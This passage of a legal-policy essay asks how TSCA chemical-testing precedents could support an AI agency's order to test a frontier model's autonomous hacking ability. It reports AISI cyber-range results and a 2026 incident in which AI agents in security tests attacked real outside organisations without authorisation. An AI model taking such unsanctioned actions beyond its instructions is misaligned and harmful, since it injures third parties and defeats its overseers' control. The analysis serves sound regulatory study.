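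The number of workers does not explain the different outcomes, since 400 were enough in Judge Wald's case. In *Shell*, the EPA's written record suggested that contact with the chemical was unlikely, and its lawyers then gave the court a different account. Judge Jolly never decided how strong the evidence had to be. He acknowledged that facts change after every agency decision, but sent this case back because it was so close that the changed facts might decide it.

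An agency that regulates AI should take *Shell* seriously, even though later courts found it of little help in interpreting the statute. Developers release new models every few months, while the use of an industrial solvent changes over years. By the time a court heard a challenge to the hypothetical order, one side would almost certainly have new results to cite. A court that thought the original evidence was strong could ignore the new results under the usual rule limiting review to the record. In a close case, the order might be suspended for longer than the evaluation would have taken.

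### The higher standard for restricting a product

Benzene, which is found in petrol and used to make many chemicals, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of leukaemia at or below 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible.

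The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit and show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". He did not demand a precise calculation. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

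One study in OSHA's record shows how far apart the two standards are. Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected, and the three men appeared never to have been exposed to more than 2 to 9 parts per million of benzene. Dow's researchers declined to attribute the deaths to low levels of benzene, because the men had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens. The study did not justify OSHA's new limit, but it would almost certainly have justified a test under TSCA, because it gives a concrete reason for concern and leaves open a question that a test could answer. Stevens noted that OSHA could require monitoring and medical examinations even for workers exposed to less benzene than a properly set limit allowed.

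Wald listed the Benzene case among rulings on restrictions, which she thought gave little guidance on a power to require testing. A developer would argue that an order delaying a release is also a restriction. The argument has some force, because the House committee had justified the lower threshold on the ground that a test rule has a milder effect than a restriction, and the makers of 2-ethylhexanoic acid could keep selling it throughout. But the hypothetical order delays the release by weeks, and the agency would need a new and stronger case to keep the model off the market after that. A court would probably still apply the lower threshold but examine the facts more closely.

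### Whether courts would read an AI law the same way

Wald decided her case under *Chevron*. She held only that the EPA's reading of "may present" was permissible, and left open whether the industry's stricter reading was also permissible. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, it said it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, so Wald's ruling remains a precedent on chemicals. It would not settle how courts should read a new AI statute.

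The agency would have good arguments for the same result. Courts generally presume that when Congress borrows words judges have already interpreted, it wants to keep the interpretation. Congress also kept "may present an unreasonable risk" when it amended section 4 in 2016. *Ausimont* may now be the more useful case, because Weis's opinion for the court interpreted the phrase without relying on deference to the EPA. His "reasonable and legitimate cause for concern" is close to Wald's standard in practice.

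However, the invented law copies only the testing section, so a court could not compare "may present" with the stronger words of section 6, a comparison that was central to Wald's reasoning. The developer could argue that "unreasonable risk" is the only threshold in the law and that the court should interpret it strictly. The word "may" still counts against that argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the agency need not show that harm is probable.

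### Evidence about frontier models

Wald's two requirements, toxicity and contact, both have counterparts in AI. Toxicity corresponds to what a model can do. Contact corresponds to the chance that a user gets round the model's safeguards, or the model acts without instructions, and the victim's defences then fail to prevent the harm.

The best public evidence about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared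 with 16 for the next best model.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave an earlier count of 2 of 10.

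AISI's test networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken in during every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position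 than AISI had intended. But AISI also saw the models do original security research it had not seen before, and it described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

A court would probably find this more than enough evidence of ability, but it would have more doubts about whether the ability leads to actual attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the results do not show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team". But many organisations have no such team. Help Net Security reports that Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. An agency could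 put that judgment in its record as expert evidence that vulnerable targets exist.

Incidents outside the laboratory are better evidence that harm can reach someone. In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing security tests attacked outside systems without authorisation. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. OpenAI also says the instructions had identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack.

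The incident resembles the gas leaks in *Ausimont*, where brief failures of sealed equipment were enough to justify a test. A developer would answer that these agents had been told to hack something, and that ordinary customers use models for other tasks. The incident is therefore weak evidence about everyday use, but it shows that instructions and a test environment did not always contain the agents.

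An agency can also use developers' own risk ratings as evidence. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. A company that has given its model that rating would struggle to argue in court that the danger is theoretical. The rating would help an agency in the same way as the glove survey, in which the industry's own answers helped the EPA most. But if candid ratings make compulsory testing more likely, agencies should expect some companies to write less candid ones.

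### From an earlier model to its successor

The main evidence behind the hypothetical order concerns a different model from the one the agency wants to test. The valproic acid comparison gives the agency a precedent for reasoning from one product to a similar one. In chemistry, this reasoning has a physical basis, because molecules with similar structures often behave similarly in the body. But nobody can yet inspect two AI models and predict that they will have the same abilities, so the agency has to rely on what successive models have done in tests.

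Given these results, one model's success on a test is good evidence that its successor will succeed too. Developers usually build a new model to do more than the last one, and the 2026 results fit that pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that success on the easiest group of real-world hacking tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. After testing the two versions of Mythos Preview, AISI also warned that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable.

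A predecessor's failure is much weaker evidence that its successor is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run. Before anyone had tested GPT-6 Astra, an agency that looked only at that simulation would have had no reason for concern. The analogy therefore helps an agency least when a model's abilities jump suddenly, which is also when an early test would be most valuable. The agency would then need other evidence, such as the developer's internal results or the performance of a rival's model.

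The developer could rebut the comparison by showing that the new model is smaller and cheaper than the old one or specialised for another purpose, or that hacking material was removed from its training data. Under Wald's approach, such facts would defeat the order only if they made the suspicion merely theoretical. A general claim that every model is different would not be enough, because the chemical industry made much the same claim about chemicals and lost.

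The small number of attempts matters less for an order to test than it would for setting a safety limit. With 3 successes in 10, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval), which is far too wide a range for setting a limit. But even a 7% success rate is a cause for concern, because an attacker can run the model again after it fails.

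### One danger at a time

Evidence that a model can break into networks does little to show whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) studied the biological question in a randomised trial, in which people without laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. On the main measure, completing the core tasks, 5.2% of those with access to AI models succeeded, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance could produce. A developer would cite the trial against any order for biological testing, and the agency could not rebut it with the Mythos and Astra results.

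The trial would not rule out such an order either. It used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group succeeded that it could have detected only a large effect. But the agency would have to cite some positive evidence about biology, because an inconclusive study is not by itself a reason for suspicion.

The text of TSCA leads to the same conclusion. As Jolly quotes it, section 4 at the time required a finding that testing "with respect to such effects" was necessary, which ties the test to the harm the agency suspects. The EPA did this in both 1988 cases. For 2-ethylhexanoic acid, it made separate arguments about harm to the foetus and harm to the liver. For the fluoroalkenes, it ordered reproductive tests on one gas, organ tests on another, cancer studies on two and tests for genetic damage on all four.

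Even within cybersecurity, the agency has to say which danger it means, because a model that attacks networks by itself poses a different risk from one that helps an unskilled person attack them. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, with 157 participants, of the help AI gives to less skilled attackers. AISI's simulations measured attacks without human help, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could assist a person. The hypothetical order concerns attacks without human help, so results like AISI's are the relevant ones.

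### A finding for the hypothetical order

The agency in the hypothetical order might write the following. The text is invented, like the order itself:

> The agency finds that the developer's new model may present an unreasonable risk of injury by attacking computer networks without human help. The developer's previous model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The agency expects the new model to be at least as capable, because newer models outperformed older ones at similar tasks in published tests in 2026, and the developer has given no reason to expect a decline. Many organisations run networks with weak defences, and a successful attack could shut down essential services. The agency does not find that the model will cause such harm. This finding supports testing only for autonomous network attacks.

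The draft does not presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, which is the mistake OSHA made with benzene. It covers only one danger and states what the agency does not know. It omits the number of users and the computing power used in training because neither shows that the model can carry out an attack.

The developer's best reply is that the agency has shown what the model can do, but not how it would harm anyone. Wald required the EPA to connect the suspected toxicity with workers' likely exposure. An attack on a simulated network harms no one, and the draft contains nothing about whether a customer could make the released model attack a real target. The developer would describe its safeguards and ask for one example of their failure. If the previous model was already on sale, the developer would add that no serious attack had followed. Sceptics made a similar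 point about GPT-5.5. It matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, but its release "didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe", as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts it.

The absence of a catastrophe is not a strong argument against a test. Under Section 4, the EPA does not have to wait for injuries, and Wald accepted that rare accidents could be enough. The existence of safeguards is a more serious argument. Safeguards serve the same purpose for an AI model as gloves did for the chemical workers. The EPA won that case because a quarter of the companies admitted that the acid sometimes reached their workers' skin, not because gloves can leak.

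The agency needs a comparable fact before it issues the order. It could ask the developer how often users have got past the safeguards on its previous model, and record the answer or the refusal to give one. It could also cite published cases in which testers bypassed those safeguards, or incidents in which the developer's AI agents acted outside their instructions. One documented failure would probably be enough to show that the route to a victim is more than theoretical. Without one, a court could treat the case as close, as Jolly did with mesityl oxide, and suspend the order while the agency looked for the evidence.

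## The finding that many people are exposed

An agency cannot make the risk finding without a concrete reason to suspect harm. But TSCA also lets the EPA require tests without any evidence that a chemical is toxic, if companies make a great deal of it and it reaches many people or enters the environment in large quantities. The members of Congress who settled the final text in 1976 explained that companies should sometimes have to test a chemical even when nothing suggests it is hazardous.

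This route makes it easier to order a broad set of tests. The EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006) relied on exposure to require screening tests on 17 chemicals for poisoning, reproductive harm, genetic damage, harm to fish and other effects. The agency did not have to show that it suspected each chemical of causing each effect. An AI agency could use the same route to have a widely used model tested for hacking, biological and other dangers at once, without collecting separate evidence on each.

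### The cumene case

Cumene is a liquid used to make phenol and acetone. American companies made about 3.3 billion pounds of it in 1984, and nearly all the plants that produced or processed it were near Houston or Philadelphia. In 1985 the EPA proposed tests on grounds of both risk and exposure. The industry cast doubt on the EPA's main study of mutations and cancer and submitted negative results of its own, and the EPA dropped the risk finding. Its final rule of 1988 relied on exposure alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and five companies challenged the rule.

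The EPA estimated that the plants leaked 3 million pounds of cumene into the air each year. The industry objected that this figure came from a five-year-old study of two plants and ignored newer pollution controls. Its own study, based on eleven of the sixteen plants, gave 844,000 pounds. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Garwood (1990), writing for the Fifth Circuit, accepted the EPA's figure as a reasonable "ball-park estimate". The EPA had pointed out defects in the industry's study, including its failure to account properly for leaks from processing. Garwood added that a word like "substantial" suggests a rough approximation is enough.

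He also accepted the EPA's account of who breathed the cumene. Nationally, road vehicles emitted about five times as much cumene as the plants. But the EPA calculated that in the areas near the plants, where about 13.5 million people lived, the plants emitted about 3.6 times as much as the vehicles.

The court rejected the EPA's finding that the plants also released cumene into water. Analysts had found cumene in 204 of 4,000 samples of industrial waste water, but none of the 204 came from a cumene plant, and the EPA had not shown that cumene plants resembled the factories sampled. An EPA contractor had argued that it was unreasonable to assume the plants discharged no measurable cumene. Garwood replied that this argument relieved the EPA of its burden of producing evidence. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it had no figures on a model's use and assumed that people used it as they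 use other software.

### What "substantial" means

The industry argued that a quantity is substantial only if it could realistically cause harm, assuming the chemical is highly toxic. Garwood found this plausible but held that the EPA did not have to adopt it. The exposure provision does not mention risk or toxicity, and the statute already guards against pointless tests. The EPA cannot require testing under this provision if existing information lets it reasonably predict that a chemical will do no harm.

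The EPA still had to say what it meant, and its rule contained no definition. In 1981 it had declined to set numerical limits until it gained more experience, and it had published no further standard since. Section 4 covers human exposure that is "significant or substantial", and the EPA's lawyers told the court that "significant" referred to the amount of a chemical reaching people and "substantial" to the number of people. Garwood refused to rely on this explanation because it did not appear in the rule. He also noted that if only the number of people mattered, it made no sense for the EPA to give 800 workers so much attention in the rule when millions of residents were also exposed.

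The court sent the rule back and told the EPA to state its criteria for finding the release and the exposure "substantial," and to say whether either finding would justify the tests by itself. Garwood left the rule in force, partly because the companies had doubtless finished the first tests. Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990) describes the court as generally upholding the rule. That is fair as to the evidence, but the EPA's whole case depended on the word "substantial," which it had failed to explain.

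Garwood did not decide whether the number of people exposed could be enough. He deferred to the EPA on the meaning of "substantial" in a way that *Loper Bright* no longer allows, but a court would probably still find that such an imprecise word leaves the agency some discretion.

### The EPA's numbers

The EPA answered the court in May 1993 with numerical criteria, which the EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* summarises. The cumene figures show how they work:

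| What the EPA counts | Level it treats as substantial | Cumene |
|---|---|---|
| Production, including imports | 1 million pounds a year | 3.3 billion pounds |
| Release to the environment | 1 million pounds, or 10% of production | 3 million pounds (industry estimate: 844,000) |
| Workers exposed | 1,000 | 700 to 800 |
| Consumers exposed | 10,000 | No estimate |
| General population exposed | 100,000 | About 13.5 million |

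A chemical has to meet the production criterion and one of the others. The EPA judges "significant" exposure case by case. Under these criteria, the workers discussed at length in the cumene rule would not have been enough. The dispute over leaks would have mattered more, because the industry's estimate is below the release threshold and the EPA's is well above it. The residents alone would have been enough if the EPA had said it was relying on them.

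When companies challenged the numbers in the rulemaking for the 17 chemicals, the EPA answered that "substantial" reasonably means a large number, and that nobody had proposed a better one. It had a stronger argument for the production figure. According to the EPA, chemicals made in quantities of at least 1 million pounds were only about 11% of those on its inventory but 95% of American chemical production. Two industry associations had also called the figure reasonable. The EPA described all the numbers as guidance and remained free to consider other factors.

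In 2006, the EPA was still relying on national exposure estimates from a survey done between 1980 and 1983, in which government surveyors walked through 4,490 workplaces and recorded which chemicals could reach workers' bodies. Coal and coke producers said only 103 workers could come into contact with light oil, a by-product of making coke. The survey's estimate was 3,047, and the EPA kept that figure because 2,559 of those workers were roofers, whom the producers had not counted. An explosives company said eight of its employees were exposed to one chemical, but it gave no figures for other suppliers or for its customers. The EPA did drop a chemical whose makers showed they produced much less than 1 million pounds.

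These disputes suggest that a company needs to count everyone its product reaches, including its customers' customers. Many people use an AI model inside another company's product and may not know which model it is. A developer that counted only its own subscribers would be open to the same criticism as the light oil producers. The agency could not expect to rely on a 20-year-old survey, though, because a model's use can change completely in a few months.

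### What to count instead of pounds

A developer trains a model once and can then copy it for almost nothing. The nearest equivalent to pounds of a chemical is probably the amount of work the model does, such as the number of requests it answers in a month. US rules and proposals have mostly relied instead on the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule and California's 2025 act all set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

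A common approximation of the number of operations needed to train a model multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text used in training). A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^26, operations, which is the figure in the hypothetical order. The developer knows this number before anyone uses the model, and an agency can check it against how many chips the developer used and for how long. A rule has to specify whether later rounds of training count, as they do in California.

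Training computation measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do. A developer can obtain strong abilities below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by giving a model more time to reason when someone uses it. A weather-forecasting model could exceed the threshold and be unable to hack anything. Training computation also doesn't measure exposure, because it would be the same if the developer never released the model.

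An agency could not defend a threshold of 10^26 just by noting that California uses it, because a legislature can choose a round number without giving reasons. The agency would need a list of existing models, with the computation used to train each one, how much people use it and how it performs on tests. If a small share of models above the threshold accounted for most of the use, the agency could make an argument like the one the EPA made with its 11% and 95% figures. It would also have to repeat this analysis regularly as training methods improve.

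California adds a revenue threshold and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to prove from audited accounts and shows which companies can afford compliance, but it is poor evidence of exposure. A start-up can give away a powerful model that millions of people download, while a large company can build a model that only its accountants use. Section 4 also concerns exposure to the product, so a court might find that Congress did not intend the agency to consider the maker's size. An agency could more safely use revenue to decide which small companies deserve more time.

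The number of users is much closer to what the EPA counts, but the agency has to decide who is a user. One person may have three accounts, and one business account may serve a million people. Monthly active users, including those who reach the model through other companies' products, would be a better measure than registrations. The agency could get the figures from developers and the businesses that buy access, and it should publish how it removes duplicates.

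Even a perfect count of users would leave out the victims of a cyberattack, who may never have used the model. The residents near the cumene plants had not bought cumene either, but the EPA could show how the chemical reached them. Garwood insisted that "substantial" must exclude something, and it would not if an AI agency counted everyone with a bank account as exposed to every model.

Access to tools is a different kind of measure, because a model that can run programs, browse the internet and use passwords can affect people more directly than one that only writes text for a human to read. This resembles "significant" exposure, which the EPA judges by factors such as how direct or prolonged the contact is. A bare list of tools would misclassify some models, because some tools, such as a calculator, barely increase a model's ability to affect people, and because customers can connect a text-only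 model to their own software. The record should describe what the tools let the model do, how long it runs without supervision, and whether the developer can prevent customers from adding more tools.

The number of users is the best of the four measures for the exposure finding. Where a system has few users, its access to tools can serve as a second ground. Training computation is more useful for deciding which models to examine first.

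### A model that nobody uses yet

The developer in the hypothetical order could object that nobody is exposed to its model because it has no users. The wording of section 4 largely answers this objection, because it covers a chemical that companies "will" produce in substantial quantities and to which there "may be" exposure. Garwood noted that the language on release and exposure requires less certainty than the language on production.

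The EPA also estimates exposure before a product reaches the market, under section 5 of TSCA, which requires companies to notify it before they make a new chemical. The EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* applies when estimated production is at least 100,000 kilograms a year, and one of its criteria is exposure of more than 1,000 workers. The agency usually obtains the tests through a negotiated consent order.

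For an AI model, the best evidence of exposure would be the developer's own launch plan, supported by its previous model's user numbers and its contracts with business customers. A developer that has told investors to expect 40 million users would find it hard to argue in court that the figure is speculative. But it could change its plan and begin with a small release, so the agency should state the period its forecast covers and ask the developer to report any large increase in access.

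Internal use is a weaker answer to the objection. If more than 1,000 of the developer's employees already work with the model, the agency could point to the EPA's figure for workers, but employees are not the people a hacking test is meant to protect. The agency would do better to ask whether the developer lets the model act on connected systems before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during security tests, without any customer asking them to. Those attacks could support a finding of significant exposure if the record shows that this developer gives its unreleased model similar access.

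### An exposure finding for the hypothetical order

The agency could not base the hypothetical order on exposure, because section 4 allows it to require tests on that ground only by rule. The EPA took two years and eight months to get from a proposed rule to a final one for cumene, and more than five years for the 17 chemicals. A rule for a single AI model would take effect long after the developer had replaced the model, so the agency would need a general rule covering any future model that meets set criteria. Section 26 of TSCA lets the EPA act on categories of chemicals, but the invented law copies only section 4. A developer could therefore argue that the agency has to name each model, so Congress would be wise to copy the provision on categories too.

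If such a rule were already in force, the agency's finding for this model might read as follows. The text and its survey figures are invented:

> The agency finds that the developer will produce the new model in substantial quantities and that there may be substantial human exposure to it. The agency's threshold for substantial production is 10^26 training operations. Of the 80 models it surveyed, 9 exceed this threshold, and they answer 94% of all requests. The new model was trained with 3×10^26 operations. The agency's threshold for substantial exposure is 1 million users a month. With that many users, if one in 100,000 misused a model, ten people would be misusing it. The developer plans to offer the new model to 40 million users within three months of release. The agency makes no finding that the model is dangerous.

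The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and the draft presents it as one. At that rate, 40 million users would include 400 who misused the model. The cumene court did not require agencies to link the number of people to possible harm in this way, but it left them free to do so. The link helps explain why the number matters.

The developer's best objection would be that training computation is not a quantity of anything produced, since there is only one model. The survey helps the agency by linking computation to the amount of work that models do, but a statute written for AI should define production directly. The developer would also say that most of its users only want help with letters and homework. In a report on TSCA, a House committee wrote that the duration and intensity of exposure may be relevant, as well as the number of people exposed. The agency could strengthen the finding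 by stating how many users will be able to let the model run programs unattended.

Suppose the developer offers the model to 200 vetted customers. The number of customers falls by a factor of 200,000, but the training computation stays the same. If the customers are individual researchers, the finding of substantial exposure fails by a wide margin. If they are companies, the agency has to find out how many people the model would reach through them. Two hundred banks and software firms could expose millions of people to the model, and the original finding might hold if the agency had better evidence.

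Suppose instead that the 200 are security firms, each with a small team that uses the model to look for weaknesses in clients' networks. The agency could then try to show significant exposure, but it would need contracts or usage records as evidence that the firms give the model hacking tools and let it work for hours on live systems. The developer would reply that the clients agreed to this and that professionals supervise the work. The agency would probably lose with only the customer list, but it would have a reasonable case if the records showed the model reaching systems outside the clients' networks.

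The smaller release would have less effect on the risk finding, because the previous model's test results would be just as relevant. The agency could still proceed by order, but it would need evidence that a vetted customer could misuse the model or lose control of it.

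## The finding that existing information is insufficient

Whether an agency relies on risk or on exposure, section 4 of TSCA also requires it to find that existing information is insufficient to determine or predict the product's effects, and that testing is necessary to provide the missing information. The developer in the hypothetical order has already published a report on its model's cyber abilities, and would argue that this report gives the agency sufficient information.

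### The circular problem in the 1976 Act

To order a test on grounds of risk, the EPA had to show that it had some evidence of harm and that the evidence was too thin to judge the harm. If nobody had studied a chemical, the EPA could easily show that the evidence was too thin, but it might never have the evidence of harm it needed to order a test. *Chemical Regulation*, published in 2009 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that the EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could make companies test their chemicals further.

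The EPA obtained very few tests. By 1990 it had complete data on only six of the more than 60,000 chemicals on its inventory, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). A year later, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) counted 22 chemicals with test results, 13 of which the EPA had assessed. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

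The circular problem explains only part of this record. Judge Wald set a low threshold for the risk finding in 1988, and the exposure route required no evidence of harm. But until 2016 the EPA could compel a test only by making a rule. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2006), GAO testimony to a Senate committee, reported that a test rule took 2 to 10 years to finish and could cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars. GAO's 2013 *Chemical Regulation* put the time at 3 to 5 years for a rule, plus 2 to 2½ years for the companies to do the tests. At that pace the EPA would have had few chemicals tested even if Congress had required no evidence of risk.

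Industry representatives told GAO that the EPA already had enough power because it could require companies to hand over the data they held, and then decide whether it needed new tests. EPA officials answered that this required two successive rules, each of which could take months or years to make. Starting in 1998, the agency asked companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least 1 million pounds a year. Companies agreed for most of the chemicals. By 2006, according to Stephenson, they had still not volunteered for more than 200, and EPA officials saw compulsory testing as the only practical way to get data that companies would not provide.

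### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments required the EPA to sort chemicals into high and low priority and to evaluate the risks of each high-priority chemical, normally within three years. Congress also added section 4(a)(2), which lets the EPA require testing to inform these decisions. The EPA can use this power without a finding of risk if it needs new information for a purpose listed in the statute, such as meeting another federal agency's regulatory needs. It may also order tests to decide a chemical's priority, but it must then assign that priority within 90 days of receiving the results.

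A lack of information about a chemical can therefore justify a test, but the EPA must document in its statement of need what information is missing. Section 4(a)(3) in the U.S. Code requires the agency to explain this gap, how it used existing information, why it chose an order over a rule or a consent agreement, and why it decided to require any tests on vertebrate animals. The section's requirements on screening tests and costs also apply.

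### An order to test a solvent on quail

1,1,2-trichloroethane is a liquid that companies use mainly to make plastics and petrochemicals. The EPA gave it high priority in December 2019, which started a risk evaluation due by June 2023. In January 2021 the agency ordered tests on midges and studies of workers' exposure. Its second order, issued to seven companies on 24 March 2022, required tests of whether long-term exposure harms reproduction in earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would feed the chemical continuously to northern bobwhite quail.

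The order, attached to Vinyl Institute's *Petition for Review* (2022), contains a statement of need about five pages long. The EPA said it intended to assess risks to land animals as well as aquatic ones. It had searched the scientific literature, technical reports, public comments and companies' earlier submissions, and used software to find seven structurally similar chemicals. It found data on short-term exposure in birds and long-term exposure in mammals, but none on long-term exposure in birds.

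The EPA gave two reasons to think the gap mattered. In a 1979 study by Elovaara, injecting the chemical into eggs had harmed the development of chick embryos. Government monitoring had found the chemical in soil, sediment and water, where birds could encounter it. The EPA wrote that it had identified no approved or readily available alternative to animal testing that could fill the gap. It chose an order because that would be quicker than a rule or a consent agreement.

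Companies could run the tests, claim an exemption, show that they did not handle the chemical, or submit existing studies they believed the EPA had not considered. If a study answered the question, the EPA would cancel the test. The Vinyl Institute, a trade association acting for the seven companies, agreed to run both tests but also asked the D.C. Circuit to set aside the order, challenging only the bird test. Two groups opposed to animal experiments, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, filed a brief supporting the manufacturers.

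### How the EPA lost

On 5 July 2024 the court ruled for the manufacturers, in what Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024) called the first judicial opinion on the power that Congress had created in 2016. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Henderson (2024) considered six points:

| Point in dispute | What the EPA had published | Ruling |
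|---|---|---|
| Need for new information and use of existing information | Its searches, the list of similar chemicals and a discussion of the egg study | Inadequate, because the order left other relevant studies unexplained |
| Basis for testing vertebrates | A statement that no alternative method would work | Inadequate |
| Screening before advanced tests | The same review of existing information | A review can take the place of screening tests, but this one was inadequate |
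| Choice of an order | That an order would be quicker | Adequate |
| Birds' exposure at potentially toxic levels | Monitoring data from soil, sediment and water | The EPA did not have to show this |
| Costs and availability of laboratories | Nothing | Inadequate |

The EPA's table listed a short-term study of birds exposed to a similar chemical and a long-term study of mammals exposed to this one. The order did not identify either study or say why neither was enough to answer the question about quail. An EPA official later told the court that toxicologists do not extrapolate from mammals to birds because the two differ too much in anatomy and physiology. Henderson held that this explanation belonged in the statement of need.

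The same thing happened with alternatives to animal testing. In its brief, the EPA explained why three computer tools could not replace the quail test. One had found no similar chemicals, another predicted harm only to aquatic species, and the third dealt with cancer in humans. The agency had recorded its analysis in spreadsheets before issuing the order, along with an estimate that the test would cost $288,283. But it had not published the spreadsheets, and the Vinyl Institute saw them only after it sued.

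The EPA argued that its internal files were part of "the record taken as a whole", which the statute required the court to review. Henderson disagreed, relying partly on the *Chenery* rule against reasons given after the decision. She held that Congress could not have meant the record to include material the agency had kept from the public when it acted. She gave no weight to the argument that the companies could have asked to see the files, because the EPA had the burden of justifying the order. She accepted, however, that the EPA did not have to list every study it had looked at.

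Courts reviewing an agency under the APA usually consider everything the agency had before it, published or not. *Chenery* limits the reasons an agency can rely on, and Henderson's ruling went further by excluding some of the evidence. She was interpreting TSCA and followed Wald in treating its substantial evidence standard as stricter than the APA's. An agency acting under another statute could argue that the exclusion does not apply to it.

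In August 2022 Vinyl Institute asked the court to add the manufacturers' unpublished report by Stantec, a scientific consultancy, to the record. TSCA allows this if the new material matters and the party had reasonable grounds for not submitting it to the agency. Vinyl Institute said it could not have known what the EPA had already considered. Henderson replied that the order had invited companies to submit whatever they *believed* the EPA had not considered, and that they could have responded to a 119-page document on the scope of the risk evaluation. They had 30 days and did not ask for more, though they could have. She added that the invitation was genuine, since the EPA had cancelled a test of another chemical after a company sent in a study.

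The court vacated the order and sent the matter back without discussing whether to leave the order in force in the meantime. This was a severe result, since a few more sentences would have repaired most of the EPA's omissions. Henderson even found substantial evidence that the agency needed long-term data on birds. But the EPA had no answer on laboratories, because it had not considered their availability in either its published or its unpublished material. And a company with 30 days to decide whether to run a test or submit a study needs to know why the agency has rejected the existing studies.

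### What the court left open and what the EPA did next

Henderson did not decide whether an agency may support an order with confidential material that it shows to the company but not to the public. Her reasoning refers both to what companies knew before they sued and to what the public could see. She also did not need to say what would justify skipping the screening stage altogether, although she called the standard for doing so high. Judge Walker did not join her on the choice of an order or on the birds' exposure, and wrote no opinion explaining why. Two of the three judges still supported her rulings on those points.

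The EPA does not appear to have reissued the bird order. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) reported at the end of June that the agency's last order under section 4 dated from October 2024. The agency's testing work that year concentrated on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The court's ruling may have contributed to the pause, but Duvall and colleagues point to another cause. They expect the EPA to wait until 2027, when companies must hand over their existing studies of five high-priority chemicals. Industry had recommended a similar sequence to GAO two decades earlier. In June 2026 the EPA also added 13 methods to its list of alternatives to animal tests, so a future order to test birds may need a longer explanation.

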